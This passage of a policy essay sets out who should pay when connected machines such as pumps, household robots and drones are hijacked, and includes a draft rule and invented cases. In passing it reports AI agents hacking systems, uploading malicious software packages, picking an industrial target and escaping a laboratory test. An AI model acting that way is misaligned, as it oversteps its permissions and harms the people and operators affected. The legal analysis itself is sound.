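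Those answers can be wrong. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel an Illinois electronics manufacturer's policy, saying the company had overstated its use of a second login check. The company agreed to the cancellation. Insurers need some such remedy, or customers would have no reason to answer truthfully. But if the policy had covered injuries caused by a hijacked machine, the victims would have lost their compensation because of a form they had never seen. Under compulsory hijack insurance, the insurer should pay the victim first and then recover the money from the customer who misled it, as British motor insurers often have to.

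Inspecting a controller is also harder than inspecting a boiler, because a controller that was secure in March may have a publicly known flaw in April. Insurers can still check a few things cheaply and often, such as whether a controller is visible from the internet. Intruders got into many of the water systems through simple weaknesses like this, so an insurer that checked only for them could prevent a good number of hijacks. An insurer would need far more access to check manufacturers' servers, and a large carmaker can probably find one that asks for less access.

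## Writing the rule: trigger, defendants, defences and limits

An insurer can price hijack insurance only if it knows which hijacks count, which machines the rule covers and who pays first. The drafter should start with the trigger, because it determines how often the rule applies.

### Any hijacker, or only an AI system

Buterin's rule would apply only when an AI system takes over the equipment. Keeping that limit would narrow the new rule and leave the law on ordinary crime unchanged.

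The limit would be very hard to apply. In May 2026, attackers uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a registry of software for programmers. Independent researchers later linked the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents, partly because some packages had "oai" in their names and the code looked machine-written, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). OpenAI said it was investigating. A family whose home was flooded by a hijacked valve would rarely have even that much evidence. In other cases, a person and an AI each play a part, as in Monterrey, where a person ordered the search and Claude picked out the industrial target.

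An AI-only trigger also weakens the incentive to take care, so the rule should cover any hijack. The waterworks in the earlier example could avoid $9,000 of expected harm a year by spending $2,000. If it were liable only for AI hijacks, and victims could prove that an AI was responsible for one in five hijacks, the precaution would save it $1,800, so it would not spend the money. And if two towns leave the same factory password on their pumps, it makes little sense to make one pay because an AI agent hijacked its pumps and excuse the other because the hijacker was a teenager.

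### Any harm, or only a catastrophe

Two American proposals on AI show where a drafter might set a threshold for catastrophe. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, sets it at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion of damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

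No known intrusion into a plant has caused nearly that many casualties. The Ukrainian blackout of 2015 might count as significant disruption of infrastructure, but the flooding and pressure losses in the American water attacks probably would not. A utility manager who saw that the rule had never applied would have little reason to spend money because of it. With a threshold, a company could also owe nothing after 99 deaths but be fully liable after 100. The Institute's bill partly addresses this by adding up harm over any 12 months, which would catch an intruder who used one flaw repeatedly.

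The main advantage of a high threshold is that it spares households, but the law can do that more simply by exempting them. The rule should therefore cover any death or injury, and property damage above a small amount.

### A list of machines, or a test of what they can do

A functional definition could cover any machine that a hijacker can cause to injure someone seriously. That depends on how much energy the machine can release, whom it can reach, and whether the dangerous function accepts remote commands or relies on outside signals. The definition gives these results for machines that a list might easily miss:

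| Machine | Energy | Reach | Connection | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented electric scooter | About 2,400 joules at 25 km/h, if scooter and rider weigh 100 kg | The rider and pedestrians | The rental company's server | Yes, if the server can affect the motor or brakes during a ride |
| Lift | A loaded car can weigh over a tonne | Passengers, and anyone in the doorway | The maintenance company's remote link | Only if the link can move the car or doors |
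| Farm tractor | About 39,000 joules for 10 tonnes at 10 km/h | Farm workers, and sometimes people on a road | The maker's server; satellite steering | Yes, if either can steer or start it |

A list of cars, robots, drones and industrial controllers would probably omit the scooter and the tractor, and lawyers could argue at length about whether the box that runs a lift is an industrial controller. The functional definition also rewards safer design. If the maintenance company changes its link so that it only reports faults, the functional definition no longer covers the lift, whereas a list that included lifts still would.

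The weakness of a functional definition is that owners may not know whether it covers their machines. A farmer, for example, cannot easily find out what the tractor maker's server can do. The statute should therefore contain the test, and a regulator should publish examples of machines that pass or fail it and update them as products change. An owner who relied on a published example should be protected until the regulator changes it.

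The test also misses harm that injures nobody. An intruder who stopped every tractor of one make during harvest could cost farmers a lot of money. Contracts can deal with most of that loss, but a power cut affects people who have no contract with whoever caused it. Companies that can switch large amounts of power therefore need the separate threshold suggested earlier, based on their share of grid demand.

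### Should the AI's developer pay first?

If an AI agent hijacks a machine, the agent's developer may seem a better first defendant than anyone connected with the machine. The agent intrusions of 2026 started an argument about this in Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI laboratories were asking for a "liability exemption" and that he opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules.

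Existing law may not be enough. The main federal hacking statute requires intent, and the companies say nobody told their agents to break into those systems. A developer sued for negligence could argue that it could not have foreseen what the agent did, although The Indian Express notes that this argument weakens as such incidents become more common. Stanciuc quotes Gabriel Weil, a University of Houston law professor, who told Bloomberg that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

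Legislators and campaigners have proposed very different liability rules. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a Senate bill that would base liability on fault. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports on a stricter draft by Representative Lori Trahan. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* covers a state bill that would protect developers.

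| Proposal | When the developer could be liable |
|---|---|
| Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act | It knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack, and failed to provide reasonable safeguards |
| Trahan's draft CLAIM Act | Its AI caused harm, even if it took reasonable care |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Its frontier model caused catastrophic harm, however careful it was |
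| Illinois SB 3444 | For harm on a similar scale, only if it acted intentionally or recklessly, or had not published its safety protocol and a transparency report |

The argument for strict liability is the same as for any risky activity. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil compares AI companies with drivers, who have a reason not to text at the wheel if they must pay for anyone they hit. His argument is very strong when an agent escapes from a laboratory's own test, because the laboratory designed the test, could have isolated it better and can usually pay damages. Even the policy writer Dean Ball, who proposed a safe harbour for developers, would leave them open to liability in that case, according to *Liability for misuse of models*.

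But there may be no developer to sue, because a thief may have copied the model or a criminal may have modified one that anybody can download. Speakers at an October panel on rogue agents warned that liability is harder to establish when several parties have modified an open model (Keith, 2026, *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies*). The Future of Life Institute bill would keep a developer liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after releasing a model openly. That helps only if someone can identify the model and the developer is solvent and within reach of a court.

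The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the kind of threshold that Buterin criticised in SB-1047, but a much smaller model can try to log in to a device with its factory password. Buterin warns in *d/acc* that developers who fear lawsuits may close their models, monitor their customers or refuse to serve whole regions, which he gives as a reason to keep liability close to the user.

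Developer liability should therefore supplement the hijack-liability rule. The two can conflict over who pays first. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill, would let a company that deploys an AI system seek dismissal from a lawsuit if the developer is available and solvent. If a waterworks could get out of a case this way, flooded families would have to start again against the developer and prove that its model was the intruder.

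The waterworks should instead pay the families and then claim from the laboratory. If a court held the laboratory 70 per cent responsible for €10 million of harm, the waterworks would bear €3 million. If nobody identified the model, the waterworks would bear the full €10 million. That seems harsh if its security was good, but the families had no control over that security.

Companies can still divide the final cost by contract. Dickinson Wright describes one large AI provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause should never reduce what a victim can claim.

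### What Ohio's safe harbour covers

A safe harbour protects a defendant that followed a named security standard. Ohio has had one for data breaches since November 2018 and was the first American state to reward good security this way, according to *Ohio Law Provides Legal Safe Harbor for Compliant Cybersecurity Programs* (Perlov, 2019).

The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* gives a business a defence to a tort claim that inadequate security caused a breach of personal data. To qualify, the business must have a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as those of the US standards institute NIST or the ISO 27000 series, and must follow it in practice. When the publisher revises the framework, the business has a year to conform to the new version.

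The defence would not help a utility with a hijacked valve, because it covers only data breaches. In Ohio, a "data breach" occurs when someone accesses and acquires computerised data and so creates a risk of identity theft or other fraud. An intruder who opens a valve and copies nothing has not caused one. The defence also applies only to tort claims, so a customer could still sue for breach of contract.

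Parts of the law would transfer well to machines. It names its standards, so a business can know in advance what to do, and the business has to prove that it complied. Other parts would transfer badly, such as letting a business with few resources run a smaller programme, which is sensible for protecting a bakery's customer list but not for securing a tank of ammonia. Allowing a year to adopt a new framework is reasonable, but a year is far too long to leave a known flaw in a controller that anyone can reach from the internet.

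As suggested earlier, only small utilities should have a complete defence for following a standard. A large operator that followed one should get less protection, such as a cap on its liability.

### Caps, insurance and older machines

A cap on compensation makes insurance easier to price, but it can remove the owner's reason to limit harm. The chemical plant in the earlier example could spend $3,000 a year on a relief valve that would cut a hijack's harm from $100 million to $20 million. If the law capped compensation at $20 million, the owner would owe $20 million with or without the valve.

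Any cap on liability should be close to the worst harm that the site or fleet could plausibly do. It should rise with the number of machines, unlike the cap in the 2009 aviation convention. An operator that ignored the security standard should lose the cap.

The law should require insurance at least up to the cap, because some defendants could not otherwise afford to pay victims that much. Keith reports that the October panel discussed the Price-Anderson Act, which covers American nuclear plants, as a model for AI insurance. Each large plant buys private cover, and the whole industry shares losses above it, up to a limit. Robot manufacturers could do the same, although careful ones would object to paying for losses caused by a rival's poorly secured server.

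For older machines, the rule should treat operators and manufacturers differently. An operator can disconnect or isolate an old controller, so operators should be liable for controllers of any age after perhaps two years' notice, which would also give insurers time to write policies. A manufacturer can secure the server its old machines connect to, so it should be liable for hijacks through that server from the same date. But it may be unable to fix a radio chip in a robot it sold in 2022, and it did not include that risk in the price, so the rule should cover weaknesses inside the machine only for later sales.

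### A draft rule and three hijacks

A short version of the rule might read:

1. A hijack means gaining control of a machine's functions without the right to it, or deliberately interfering with the signals it uses to navigate. It does not matter who or what did so.
2. The rule covers any machine that a hijacker can cause to injure someone seriously.
3. The operator must compensate people for death, injury and property damage, however careful it was. A small utility pays only if it omitted a basic precaution.
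4. The operator is the business that had the right to run the machine just before the hijack. If the harmful command came through a manufacturer's server, or the machine was a household's robot, the manufacturer is the operator.
5. A household pays only if it neglected an update that carried a clear warning and would have stopped the hijack.
6. Anyone who pays can recover from others whose carelessness or defective product contributed.

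This rule is control-first because it starts with whoever can command the machine. An owner-first rule would put the owner into clause 3, whether or not the owner is a household, and drop clauses 4 and 5. In the following invented cases, the intruder is never found.

Suppose a city's large water utility pays a contractor to run a pumping station. The contractor connects a controller to the internet without changing the factory password. An intruder floods 40 homes, doing €60,000 of damage to each, and injures a resident whose losses are €600,000. The losses total €3 million.

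Under the owner-first rule, the utility pays all the damages and claims from the contractor. But if their contract limits the contractor's liability to its yearly fee of €40,000, the contractor loses very little, even though it could have changed the password in minutes. Under the control-first rule, the contractor pays first, but it has only €1.5 million in assets and insurance, so the victims get half of what they are owed.

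**Home robots.** An intruder takes over a manufacturer's server and commands 2,000 household robots. The robots injure 200 people, of whom 150 live with one of the robots and 50 are visitors. Their losses average €60,000 each, or €12 million in total.

Under the owner-first rule, the 150 would be claiming against themselves or their own families and would probably get nothing. If households can pay the visitors an average of €20,000 each, the victims receive €1 million altogether. Under the control-first rule, the manufacturer owes the full €12 million but has only €8 million.

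The owners of 100 robots had refused updates. If the flaw was only in the server, their refusal made no difference and they should owe nothing. But if the update had made the robots reject dangerous commands from the server, the other 1,900 would have stayed still, and the 100 might have injured about ten people, with losses of €600,000. The manufacturer should pay the injured visitors and, provided the warning was clear, recover what it can from the owners who refused. An owner who refused the update and was injured could receive less. The owner-first rule would treat owners who updated and owners who refused the same way.

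Suppose a survey firm rents a drone from a leasing company for a month. A spoofer steers it into a café terrace and injures several people, whose losses total €1.8 million. The survey firm was careful and has €1 million in assets and insurance, while the leasing company has €5 million.

Under the owner-first rule, the leasing company pays everything, although it chose neither the route nor the landing plan. Unless the lease makes the survey firm contribute, the firm has no reason to avoid the terrace next time. Under the control-first rule, the survey firm pays what it has and the victims are €800,000 short. Without the words "just before the hijack" in clause 4, the firm could argue that the spoofer was in control.

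A combined rule would let victims claim any shortfall from a business that owns the machine, but not from a household:

| | Harm | Victims receive, owner-first | Victims receive, control-first | Victims receive, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterworks | €3 million | €3 million | €1.5 million | €3 million |
| Home robots | €12 million | €1 million | €8 million | €8 million |
| Drone | €1.8 million | €1.8 million | €1 million | €1.8 million |

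The leasing company could fairly complain about paying €800,000 for a flight it did not plan. But it can refuse to rent to a firm with too little insurance, while the people on the terrace had no such choice. If the law required €2 million of cover for such flights, the leasing company would pay nothing.

The robot victims would still be €4 million short, and making households liable would recover little of it. Unless the manufacturer had bought at least €4 million more insurance before it sold the robots, a public fund would have to pay the rest.
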